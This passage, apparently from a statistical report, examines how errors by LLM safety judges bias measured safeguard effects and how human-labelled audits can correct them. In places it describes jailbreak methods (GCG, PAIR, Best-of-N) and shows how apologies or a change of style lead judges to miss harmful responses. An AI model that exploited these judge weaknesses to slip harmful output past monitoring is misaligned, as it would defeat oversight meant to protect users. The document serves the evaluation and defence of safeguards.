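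### Whether the errors follow the instruction or the check

So far the judge's error rates have depended on the arm, but it matters whether the instruction or the check itself causes the difference. If only the check changes how the judge errs, always-takers and never-takers have the same judged harm rates in both arms and cancel out of the estimate. What remains is the same decomposition among compliers:

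$$\text{Wald estimate} = r_{Y,u}\,[h_c(1) - h_c(0)] + h_c(1)\,\Delta\text{Se} + [1 - h_c(1)]\,\Delta f$$

Here *r*<sub>Y,u</sub> is the judge's index for unchecked responses, *h*<sub>c</sub>(1) and *h*<sub>c</sub>(0) are the compliers' harm rates with and without the check, and Δ is the value for checked responses minus the value for unchecked ones. For the judge mentioned earlier, which catches 95% of unchecked harm but only 80% of checked harm, the formula gives 0.75 × (−0.20) + 0.20 × (−0.15) = −0.18 if specificity is 0.80 for both checked and unchecked responses.

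An instruction may instead change the style of every response, including those where the model ignores the request to run a check. The judge's errors then differ between the arms for always-takers and never-takers too, and dividing by the first stage magnifies the resulting bias, just as it magnifies a failure of the exclusion restriction. In the useless safeguard example, if the instruction lowers the false positive rate from 0.20 to 0.10, the estimate is −0.075 when the first stage is 0.80 and −0.30 when it is 0.20. If the check causes the same fall, and the compliers' harm rate is 0.40, the estimate is −0.06 in both cases.

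The control text suggested earlier, which mentions the policy in a similar tone but does not ask for a check, would therefore help here too. It would make the wording of responses more alike in the two arms, which would remove some of the difference in judge errors that the instruction causes. It would not remove a difference that comes from the check itself, so the developer needs human labels from both arms to address that.

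## What audits show about the errors of safety judges

If judge errors are equally common in both arms, all they do is shrink a safeguard's estimated effect. Several teams have compared safety judges' verdicts with human labels, or tested judges on responses reworded without changing how harmful they were. None set out to compare a judge's errors with and without a safeguard, but their results show how easily those errors change.

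### How a safeguard can change the judge's errors

A safeguard changes both the amount of harm and the kinds of response a judge has to label. *REINS* (2026) compares several ways of adjusting a model's internal activations to reduce harm. Without adjustment, 1.7% of responses were safe refusals and 9.7% were safe in some other way. One method raised these shares to 16.7% and 28.0%. With another, 10.3% of responses collapsed into unusable text, compared with none from the unadjusted model.

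If a judge mislabels some kinds of response more often than others, changes like these will make its error rates differ between the arms. The table lists five ways this could happen, assuming each kind of response becomes more common in the safeguard arm.

| More common with the safeguard | Likely judge error | Effect on the estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Apologies and warnings around harmful help | Missed harm | Larger |
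| Refusals that go on to discuss the topic harmlessly | False alarm | Smaller |
| Long responses | Either | Either |
| Garbled text | False alarm | Smaller |
| Answers that sound harmful but are useless | False alarm | Smaller |

The scoring rule of StrongREJECT, a judge that several of these studies use, shows how an apology could hide harm. As *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) sets out, the judge decides whether a response is a refusal (*r* is 1 if so and 0 if not) and rates how convincing (*c*) and how specific (*s*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

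$$S = (1 - r)\,\frac{c + s - 2}{8}$$

If the judge mistakes an opening apology for a refusal, the score is zero, however detailed the instructions that follow.

The right label for a partial refusal depends on the criterion's cutoff between refusal and compliance. A judge that uses a different cutoff will make its mistakes on these responses, and a safeguard that turns full compliance into partial compliance will produce more such responses. *REINS* notes a similar ambiguity when a model discusses a dangerous topic in general terms without refusing. One judge may label the response harmful and another safe because nobody could act on it.

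The criterion for harm also affects whether flagging a useless answer is an error. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a criterion under which instructions that would never work can count as harmful, but flagging them would be a false alarm under a criterion that requires usable help. The paper cites earlier studies in which many apparently successful attacks produced answers that were invented or of no practical use, and one in which models gave deceptive answers that only sounded harmful.

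Not every judge mislabels garbled text as harmful. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a safeguard for models that take spoken requests and tests a variant that made one model produce meaningless strings. The judge labelled at most 2% of that model's responses harmful on each of four test sets.

### Apologies, length and style

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested how 11 LLM judges from 2023 and 2024 react to apologies. They paired each response with a copy that differed only by an opening apology, then asked the judge which was safer. The right answer was always a tie. The net preference for the apologetic copy (wins minus losses) was 97% for GPT-4 Turbo, 83% for GPT-4o and 67% for Claude 3 Haiku. Command R Plus was almost indifferent, while the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49%.

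These figures overstate the bias to expect in most evaluations, because even a slight preference can decide a choice between two nearly identical texts. In the second, more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models before and after the researchers added an apology to every response from one of them. The apology raised that model's win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 10 to 13 points with four other judges, and by about 1 point with the two least affected judges.

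Length had much less effect. When the researchers made responses longer without changing their meaning, no judge's win rates moved by more than 2.5 points. A safeguard that only makes a model wordier may therefore barely change the judge's errors, although longer responses usually add content too.

The judges that agreed most with human annotators were not consistently the least affected by such changes. A panel of three judges with partly opposite biases was more robust than most single judges, but apologies still affected its judgments.

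The judges chose the safer of two responses, so the study gives no estimate of their sensitivity or specificity. If judges also favor apologetic responses when giving yes-or-no verdicts, an apology should make them less likely to flag any response, harmful or not. A safeguard that makes a model more apologetic would then look more effective than it is.

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *Know Thy Judge*. They took 100 responses, half of them harmful according to human annotators, and had an LLM rewrite them as bullet points, in a formal news tone or as a story. New human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the rewrites, so any change in a judge's error rates should come from the style.

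The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were told as stories, while its false positive rate fell from 22% to 14%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer harmful responses when they were told as stories, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

The next table applies these error rates to the running example. The control arm keeps the original style, and only the safeguard arm's style changes. The true effect is −0.20 in every cell.

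| Judge | Original style | Bullet points | News tone | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.19 | −0.28 |
| ShieldGemma | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.20 |
| Llama Guard 3 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.11 |
| WildGuard | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.26 |

An instruction to check a policy could easily make a model's answers more formal or more structured, though few safeguards would make it tell stories. If the instruction's only effect were to give responses a news tone, it would appear to reduce harm by 0.075 when judged by the HarmBench classifier and to increase harm by 0.03 when judged by Llama Guard 3.

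These calculations are illustrative, because each error rate comes from only 50 responses. A change of 0.04 is a net change of two verdicts. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful responses among the stories than among the original texts, which is unlikely to be chance, but many of the smaller shifts could be. The classifier's Youden's index was 0.66 on the original texts, compared with 0.81 on the model outputs in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, so its error rates vary between test sets as well as between styles.

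A developer could tell the judge to ignore apologies and tone, but evidence on how well judges follow such instructions is mixed. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and specialised judges and found that they could use new information, but were unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing standard of safety.

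### Accuracy by attack, model and topic

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much larger, with 6,642 human labels, and its responses came from actual attacks. The team put 100 harmful requests to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They asked directly or used one of four attack methods:

- GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's scores to choose the string.
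- PAIR has a second model rephrase the request.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

The team then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four safety judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. On average, the judges were only slightly better than chance.

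Accuracy depended on the model that wrote the response. For direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In a balanced sample, Youden's index is twice the accuracy minus one, so the classifier's index was −0.10 on Llama's responses and +0.16 on Gemma's. Across all judges, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to label.

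How well a judge separated harmful from harmless responses also depended on the attack. For responses from Llama-3.1-8B, another judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful response higher than a harmless one between 48% of the time (for GCG-REINFORCE) and 64% of the time (for GCG), where chance is 50%. This measure does not depend on a cut-off, so changing the cut-off would not have solved the problem.

Some topics were much easier than others. When the team kept only the 41 requests the judges handled best, average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70%. Part of that rise is probably luck, because the team chose the requests based on the judges' accuracy on them.

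Differences like these can change which attack looks most dangerous. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate based on the judge's labels, but the lowest after adjustment for false positives. Best-of-N counts as successful if the judge flags even one attempt, so a false positive rate of 0.1% would almost guarantee at least one false success in 10,000 harmless responses.

The near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, because only those have human labels. This filter removed the plain refusals, which are the easiest to label. A copy of StrongREJECT would flag everything that remained, so it would be right about half of a balanced sample even if it made very few mistakes in the test as a whole. The four judges probably share some of StrongREJECT's mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that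 the other three judges all got wrong.

The filter also makes it impossible to estimate how much harm the judges miss in the full test, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed as safe. By the paper's counts, most of StrongREJECT's flags were false alarms, since only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) were truly harmful. The text gives the harmful share as 78%, but it also says that labels become rarer toward the harmful end of the scale, which fits the counts better.

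The team did not test any defences. They suspect that some would make judging harder, such as training a model to answer unsafe requests with nonsense. All four judges also date from 2024 or earlier, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how accurately a current frontier model would judge.

### Studies that report high agreement

In other studies, judges' labels almost always match human labels. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a person labeled 250 responses that GPT-4o had already classified, and 248 of the labels matched.

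The task was easier than judging harm, though. GPT-4o classified responses as compliance, refusal or partial refusal, to count unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. Both disagreements were about whether a refusal was full or partial. In one, the user asked where to have a sick dog put down, and the model declined but suggested contacting a vet. The check did not cover StrongREJECT, which Li and Kasneci used to measure attack success.

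High agreement is also easy to achieve when harm is rare. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, two ways of scoring harm agreed on 98.8% of responses from a model with a basic safety prompt, but nearly all the agreement was on harmless responses, and Cohen's kappa was only 0.387. If both methods flagged the same number of responses, these figures imply that each flagged about 1% of them, and that only about four in ten of the responses flagged by one were also flagged by the other.

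Kim and Kim (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Refuse without Refusal* because they deliberately changed how models refuse. They trained models on safety examples that either opened with a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" or gave only the reasons for refusing. When a user asked how to blow up a house, a model trained on reasons alone replied that doing so is illegal and dangerous, without saying that it would not help. A judge that relies on stock phrases could mistake this reply for compliance.

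Kim and Kim's judge, Llama 3.3 70B, seems to have worked well enough. Its labels for whether models had really answered harmless questions agreed well with human labels (a kappa of 0.81). With the more capable GPT-5.1 as a second judge, the rates of harmful compliance with and without the stock phrase still differed by at most 0.03. Kim and Kim also read the responses to harmful requests that the judge had labelled compliant and found no systematic difference between the two conditions, which makes a large difference in false alarms less likely. However, reading only the flagged responses could not reveal harm the judge had missed, and the paper does not give the judge's error rates for each condition.

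*REINS* used GPT-4o-mini to score its original experiment, then checked the main results by rescoring the safeguard's outputs with two newer judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The three judges disagreed on 16.83% of responses and gave different harm rates, but each judge's scores supported the conclusion that the safeguard reduces harm mainly through explicit refusals.

A result that holds with three different judges is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. But the judges could share a weakness, such as a tendency to rate anything that looks like a refusal as safe, and all exaggerate the benefit. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the older judges nearly always agreed with each other on several kinds of request but consistently disagreed with the human labels. *REINS* partly guards against this, because experts who did not know the source of the responses reviewed every case where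 the judges disagreed and a tenth of those where they agreed.

### The SARSteer audit

SARSteer adds a signal to a model's internal activations that pushes the model towards refusing. To check their judge, Lin and colleagues had people label 500 responses from five audio models, some with SARSteer and some without. The annotators did not know which model had produced a response, whether SARSteer was on or what the judge had decided.

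| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: unsafe** | 183 | 3 |
| **Human: safe** | 43 | 271 |

The judge's sensitivity was 183/186, or 0.98, and its specificity was 271/314, or 0.86. Its Youden's index was therefore about 0.85, better than the invented judge's in the running example.

Lin and colleagues conclude from the 43 false alarms and 3 missed harms that the judge overstates attack success rates and therefore understates how much the safeguard helps. With these error rates, the first conclusion holds on average for any true success rate below about 0.89, which covers nearly all of their results.

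The second conclusion follows only if the error rates are the same with and without the safeguard. A judge that overstates harm in both arms can still exaggerate the difference between them if it overstates harm more in the control arm. The audit covered both arms, but the paper reports only the pooled table.

The paper's other results show that the pooled rates cannot apply everywhere. On one set of 520 spoken requests, the judge flagged 2.9% of Qwen2-Audio's responses without the safeguard and 0.6% with it. The judge's false positive rate there must have been far below the audit's 13.7% (43 of 314).

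The way the researchers chose the 500 responses may partly explain this. The judge flagged 45% of them, but on the paper's main test set it flagged an average of 30% of the five models' responses without the safeguard and 17% with it. So the audit probably included a larger share of flagged responses than a random sample would have, which would make false alarms look more common and missed harm look rarer than they are.

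Results for another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, show how much the estimated effect depends on the judge having equal error rates with and without the safeguard. The safeguard lowered the model's measured attack success rate by 10.8 percentage points, from 42.0% to 31.2%. The next table assumes that the pooled error rates apply without the safeguard and that the safeguard does not change the judge's sensitivity.

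| False positive rate with the safeguard | True fall in attack success | What the measured fall of 10.8 points does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19.1 points | Understates the benefit |
| 13.7% (same as without it) | 12.8 points | Understates the benefit |
| 11.6% | 10.8 points | Gets it right |
| 5% | 5.4 points | Doubles the benefit |

A drop of just over 2 percentage points in the false positive rate is enough to cancel the understatement. Separate tables for the two conditions could not rule out such a drop, because even if the 314 harmless responses were split evenly between them, the difference in false positive rates would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 8 points.

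In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused and then said something harmless about the topic, such as why the request was dangerous or how to prevent the harm. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the share of harmless responses in each arm that discuss the topic in this way. A safeguard that produces more refusals might produce more of these responses, which would support the paper's conclusion, although harmless responses in the control arm are often refusals too. A safeguard that made refusals shorter would reduce the share.

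The uncertainty matters less when a safeguard has a large effect. On the same test set, SARSteer lowered Qwen2-Audio's measured attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%, a fall of 41 points. Under the same assumptions about the control arm and the judge's sensitivity, the true fall would be between 34 and 45 points, whatever the judge's false positive rate with the safeguard. The measured fall could be too large or too small, but the safeguard clearly works on that model.

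### Evidence from comparing the arms directly

None of these audits reports a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for responses with and without a safeguard. The closest direct comparison is Crayton's, described in the previous section. The scorer made different errors in two conditions that differed only in a prompt, and it overstated the effect of a follow-up message by about 7 percentage points. But the outcome measured was invented facts, the message was not a safeguard, and the reference labels came from another LLM.

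The other evidence that safeguards cause differential errors is indirect. Eiras and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can change with style even when harm stays the same, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* shows that accuracy varies with the model and the attack. The figures in *REINS* show that safeguards change the kinds of response a model gives. A judge's error rates therefore probably differ with and without a safeguard, but the difference could be anywhere from negligible to larger than the safeguard's effect.

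The direction of the bias is even harder to predict from audits of other systems. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that most judges rate a harmful answer as safer when it opens with an apology, which would exaggerate a safeguard's benefit. In the SARSteer audit, the judge wrongly flagged responses that opened with a refusal, which could hide some of the benefit. The same safeguard could easily cause both errors, and which one dominates may depend on the judge. To find the direction for a particular judge and safeguard, a developer needs human labels for responses that the judge scored in both the safeguard and control arms, including some it called harmless.

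## Correcting the estimate with human labels

If human raters label a sample of a few hundred responses from each arm, the developer can measure the judge's error rates and remove their effect from the estimate, without assuming that the rates are equal in both arms. The corrected estimate is less precise, by an amount that depends on which responses the raters label and how the developer uses the labels.

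### From labelled responses to a corrected effect

1. Run the test and record the assignment, the uptake and the judge's verdict for every case.
2. In each arm, draw one random sample from the responses the judge flagged and another from those it passed.
3. Remove anything that reveals the arm or the verdict, shuffle the responses, and have raters label them under the written criterion.
4. Weight each labelled response by the number of responses it stands for.
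5. Use the weighted labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity in each arm.
6. Correct each arm's judged harm rate, subtract the control arm's rate from the safeguard arm's, and divide by the first stage.

The correction is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates. It solves the earlier equation for the judged harm rate *p′* to recover the true one. With Se for sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate,

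$$\hat{p} = \frac{p' - f}{\text{Se} - f}$$

The denominator is Youden's index, so the judge has to do better than chance. In the running example, the corrected rate is (0.368 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.24 in the safeguard arm and (0.48 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.40 in the control arm. The difference is −0.16, and dividing it by 0.80 gives the true effect of −0.20.

The correction also works when the judge's errors differ between the arms. In an earlier version of the example, a false positive rate of 0.35 in the safeguard arm hid the effect completely. The judged rate in that arm was 0.482, and the formula still gives a corrected rate of (0.482 − 0.35) / 0.55 = 0.24.

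This correction works only if the labeled responses are weighted. Suppose the test has 2,000 cases per arm and raters label 200 flagged and 200 passed responses in each. The judge flagged 736 of the 2,000 responses in the safeguard arm, so each flagged response in the audit represents 3.68 responses and each passed one represents 6.32. The next table shows what the developer would calculate, on average, with and without these weights.

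| | Safeguard arm | Control arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity, weighted | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, unweighted | 0.94, 0.70 | 0.91, 0.79 |
| Corrected harm rate, weighted | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Corrected harm rate, unweighted | 0.11 | 0.38 |

Without the weights, the Wald estimate would be −0.35. The judge would also seem to raise more false alarms in the safeguard arm, even though its error rates are the same in both arms.

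Hiding the arm matters because raters who expect a safeguard to work may give its responses the benefit of the doubt. *Who Is the Regression About?* reports some evidence of this kind of bias. In a study of how remote work relates to pay, a human reader audited job postings that an AI model had labelled as remote or not. The relationship between the reader's own labels and pay was about three times as steep when the reader could see the salary as when it was hidden. The audit covered only 200 postings, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

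The study's first method for hiding pay was to delete every sentence that mentioned it, which also deleted the words about remote work in 6% to 12% of postings. Deleting only the pay amounts solved the problem. A developer who hides the policy check from raters should likewise delete the check without deleting anything that bears on whether the answer is harmful.

The raters, or a separate group, also need to check the record of uptake, because errors in it would still inflate the estimate. The same formula corrects the uptake rates, using the record's own sensitivity and specificity. The calculations below treat the first stage as known to be 0.80. Estimating it from 2,000 cases per arm with a perfect record would barely change the results.

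### Why raters must also read what the judge passed

Checking only flagged responses is cheaper and common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates this way, multiplying the judged rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. The product is the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful:

$$p' \times \text{precision} = \text{Se} \times p$$

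This removes the false alarms but leaves out all the harm the judge missed. In the running example, it gives −0.18, the same estimate a judge with perfect specificity would give.

Precision scaling can mislead badly if the safeguard makes harm harder for the judge to spot. Suppose a useless safeguard leaves the true harm rate at 0.40 but lowers the judge's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.60. The scaled rates would be 0.24 with the safeguard and 0.36 without it, and the estimate would show a false benefit of −0.15. Reading more flagged responses would not reveal the mistake.

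Applying the same precision to both arms is also wrong, even when the judge's error rates are equal across arms. Precision falls as harm becomes rarer, so a working safeguard lowers it, from 0.75 to 0.59 in the running example. Using the pooled precision of 0.68 for both arms would give an estimate of −0.095, which is less accurate than the uncorrected estimate.

In the job postings study, nearly all the bias came from remote postings that the AI model missed. About 95% of the postings it flagged as remote were remote according to their text, so checking only those would have made the labels look accurate. But the model missed 55% of the postings that employers had marked as remote, and the ones it missed tended to pay more. The estimated pay premium for remote jobs was about 9% with the uncorrected labels and about 15% after correction with an audit of 650 flagged and unflagged postings.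 The AI label was the treatment in that study, not the outcome, so the size of the error does not carry over to safety judges, but checking only the cases a judge flags would still overlook the ones it misses.

Measuring missed harm takes many human labels because the missed cases are among the responses that the judge passed, which are usually the majority. In the same study, the readers found no remote jobs among 336 postings from a large unflagged group with no remote-work keywords. This showed only that the true share in that group was probably below 0.9% (roughly 3 divided by the number read). A bound like that is weak for a safe model. If a judge passes 98% of responses and raters find no harm in 300 of them, undetected harm could still amount to almost 1% of all responses, which may be more than the judge detected.

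The study recommends first labelling a pilot sample of a few hundred records to see where more labelling would help, then dividing the rest of the audit among groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the spread of the errors found in it. By a similar rule, about 60% of the audit in the running example should go to flagged responses, although an even split is almost as good. If the pilot finds no errors in a group, the study assumes an error rate of 3 divided by the number of records read in that group, because assuming a rate of zero would exclude the group from the rest of the audit.

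### Standard errors

The standard error depends on how the developer obtained the audit. The simplest case is an audit from a separate run of the same test, in which raters label randomly chosen responses until they have 200 harmful and 200 harmless ones from each arm. (In the safeguard arm they would have to read about 830 responses to find 200 harmful ones.) With *n* judged responses in an arm, and *m*<sub>1</sub> harmful and *m*<sub>0</sub> harmless ones in its audit, the variance that Lee and colleagues derive for the corrected rate is approximately

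$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{1}{r_Y^2}\left[\frac{p'(1-p')}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

The first term is sampling error in the judge's verdicts, and the other two come from not knowing the judge's error rates exactly. Because each arm has its own audit, the variances add:

$$\text{SE(Wald)} = \frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\hat{p}_1) + \text{Var}(\hat{p}_0)}}{0.80}$$

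With 2,000 judged cases per arm, the corrected harm rates have standard errors of 0.035 and 0.031. The corrected effect of −0.20 has a standard error of about 0.059 and a 95% interval from −0.32 to −0.08. The uncorrected estimate of −0.14 has a smaller standard error, 0.019, but its 95% interval, from −0.18 to −0.10, does not include the true effect.

Almost 80% of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the audit, so running the judge on unlimited further responses would lower the standard error only from 0.059 to 0.052. Most of the audit's share comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, because most responses are harmless. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between harmful and harmless responses. Under this rule, about 280 of the 400 labels in the safeguard arm and 240 in the control arm would go to harmless responses, which would lower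 the standard error to 0.055.

For small audits, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group before calculating the interval. In their simulations with 200 labels, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

The formula is much less useful when harm is rare. If the true harm rate were 1%, the corrected rate from the same judge and audit would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. An estimate from human labels alone, on 400 random responses, would have a standard error of half a percentage point.

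### Pooling the two audits

If the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, the developer can combine the audits. The false positive rate then cancels in the subtraction, as Fiedler shows, leaving only Youden's index to estimate:

$$\hat{p}_1 - \hat{p}_0 = \frac{p'_1 - p'_0}{r_Y}$$

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{p'_1(1-p'_1) + p'_0(1-p'_0)}{n\,r_Y^2} + \frac{(p'_1 - p'_0)^2}{r_Y^4}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{M_0} + \frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{M_1}\right]$$

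Here *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>0</sub> are the combined numbers of harmful and harmless responses, 400 each. The standard error falls from 0.059 to about 0.029, and the interval narrows to between −0.26 and −0.14. The developer would get the same improvement by quadrupling the size of both the test and the separate audits.

The pooled correction only rescales the judged difference, so it can undo the shrinkage caused by equal errors in both arms but cannot restore an effect that unequal errors have hidden or reversed. With a false positive rate of 0.35 in the safeguard arm and 0.20 in the control arm, the pooled estimate would be almost zero, with a 95% interval of about ±0.06, and the developer would confidently conclude that a useful safeguard has little or no effect.

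This happened in the biology comparison described earlier, where the judges' raw labels wrongly put Gemma about 12 points behind Qwen. Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates estimated only from Qwen's answers. The correction divided a difference that already had the wrong sign by an index below 1, which widened Gemma's deficit to 33 points with one judge and 22 with the other. Both intervals excluded zero.

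Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident mistake but gave the developer almost no information. One interval ran from −64 to +53 points because that judge's index on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

### Testing whether the judge errs equally

It is tempting to test for equal error rates and pool the audits if the test finds no difference. The usual test for the false positive rate compares the two proportions:

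$$z = \frac{\hat{f}_1 - \hat{f}_0}{\sqrt{\bar{f}(1-\bar{f})\left(\dfrac{1}{m_{0,1}} + \dfrac{1}{m_{0,0}}\right)}}$$

where *m*<sub>0,1</sub> and *m*<sub>0,0</sub> are the numbers of harmless responses in the safeguard and control audits, and the bar marks the rate in both audits combined. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. A second test does the same for sensitivity. These versions are for simple random samples, so an audit that sampled by verdict needs standard errors that account for the weights.

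Unless the audit is large, a non-significant result is weak evidence that the two arms have the same false positive rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.20 and 0.30, the developer needs about 290 harmless responses per arm. With 200 per arm, the test would miss the difference more than a third of the time. If it did, and the safeguard arm had the higher rate, pooling the rates would give an estimate of about −0.07 instead of −0.20. Detecting a gap of 5 points instead of 10 would take about 1,100 harmless responses per arm.

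Fiedler proposes reporting the difference in Youden's index between two models with a confidence interval. The paper treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for pooling, and the results on mathematics questions support that caution. Gemma and Qwen were practically tied on these questions, and the interval for the difference in index included zero with both judges. Correcting with Qwen's error rates still put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

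Testing only the index can also miss a difference in the error rates. On engineering questions, one judge's index did not differ significantly between the models, but its specificity was 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.80 for Qwen's, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The developer should therefore test sensitivity and specificity separately, and keep the arm-by-arm estimate as the main result unless the audit is large enough to rule out any gap that matters.

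### Using the raters' own harm rates

Having raters label a random sample of the test's own responses makes it possible to get most of the precision of pooling without assuming equal errors. These labels show how the judge errs, as an audit from a separate pool of known harmful and harmless responses would, but they also show directly how common harm is in each arm.

*Prediction-powered inference* uses both kinds of information. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with the Rogan–Gladen formula. It starts with the judged harm rate and adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict in the audit:

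$$\hat{p}_{\text{PPI}} = \hat{p}' + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j - Y'_j)$$

In the safeguard arm, the average difference is −0.128, so the corrected rate is 0.368 − 0.128 = 0.24. In the control arm, the corrected rate is 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40. The developer does not have to estimate sensitivity or specificity, or divide by an index that may be close to zero. If the audit is a random sample of the arm, the corrected rate is unbiased whatever errors the judge makes.

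A tuned version decides how much to rely on the judge. It starts with the harm rate among the labelled responses and adjusts it according to whether the judge flagged more or fewer of the other responses:

$$\hat{p}_{\lambda} = \bar{Y}_{\text{audit}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}'_{\text{rest}} - \hat{p}'_{\text{audit}})$$

The estimate ignores the judge when λ is 0 and matches the basic version when λ is 1. The λ that minimises the variance rises with the judge's index. In the running example, this λ is 0.44 in the safeguard arm and 0.54 in the control arm. The next table compares the methods, all with 2,000 cases per arm.

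| Method | Human labels per arm | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | None | −0.14 | 0.019 |
| Rogan–Gladen, arm by arm | 200 harmful, 200 harmless, separate audit | −0.20 | 0.059 |
| Rogan–Gladen, pooled | The same | −0.20 if errors are equal | 0.029 |
| Human labels alone | 400 at random | −0.20 | 0.041 |
| Prediction-powered, basic | 400 at random | −0.20 | 0.041 |
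| Prediction-powered, tuned | 400 at random | −0.20 | 0.033 |
| Weighted sample by verdict | 200 flagged, 200 passed | −0.20 | 0.032 |

The last row is the six-step procedure. When the weights scale the audit up to the whole arm, the Rogan–Gladen formula returns exactly the weighted share of responses that raters called harmful. The standard error is therefore that of a stratified sample, which is much smaller than the variance formula for a separate audit gives. The error rates are still worth estimating because they show whether the judge's errors differ between arms.

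Using human labels alone works better here than correcting the judge with a separate audit, and as well as basic prediction-powered inference. Adding the judge's verdicts improves the estimate only with the right method, and even then 2,000 verdicts per arm help about as much as 210 extra human labels per arm.

Lee and colleagues work out when a Rogan–Gladen correction beats using the same labels for human evaluation alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the audit is large and judged responses cost nothing, Youden's index must exceed a threshold that is lowest, at about 0.71, when half the responses are harmful. By their formula, the threshold rises to 0.92 at a harm rate of 5% and 0.98 at 1%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close.

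Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimate is never more precise than prediction-powered inference when the audit is a random sample from the same population as the test. On real comparisons between chatbots, with about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair, the average 90% interval from tuned prediction-powered inference was 0.27 to 0.30 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

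Even a good correction method can give a poor estimate if the questions chosen for human labelling are unrepresentative by chance. In Fiedler's biology comparison, tuned prediction-powered inference got the sign right, but it estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 4.8, and three of the four intervals missed the true value. One possible reason is that the labelled questions happened to favour Gemma.

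### When the audit does not match the test

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula, because developers often reuse an old audit. If the share of harmful responses has changed since that audit but the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not, the formula remains unbiased, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased. Chen and colleagues leave such shifts to future work.

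A developer who labels only the control arm of the running example faces this problem, because harm is rarer in the safeguard arm. The judge's error rates are the same in both arms, so the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct −0.20. Prediction-powered inference would subtract 0.08 from both judged rates, which cancels in the difference and leaves the estimate at −0.14.

But the formula assumes that the judge's false positive and false negative rates are the same in both sets of data. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that response length, style and type of prompt could break that assumption, and a safeguard can change at least the first two. If the false positive rate were 0.35 in the safeguard arm, both methods would estimate an effect of about zero when using control-arm labels. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long responses, but this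 helps only if the groups capture whatever affects the judge.

The two papers rest on different assumptions about what stays constant between the audit and the test, so they do not really contradict each other. In a randomised comparison of two arms, the developer can avoid choosing between these assumptions by labelling a random sample from each arm of the test itself. Tuned prediction-powered inference is then the better choice. The Rogan–Gladen formula is useful mainly when new labels are unavailable and there is good reason to believe that the judge's error rates have not changed.

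In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small set of trusted labels for one AI system to learn what true score to expect for each judge score. To evaluate another system, they label a small sample of its responses and test whether the average gap between the trusted labels and the predictions is zero. If it isn't, the developer has to recalibrate or not report an absolute score.

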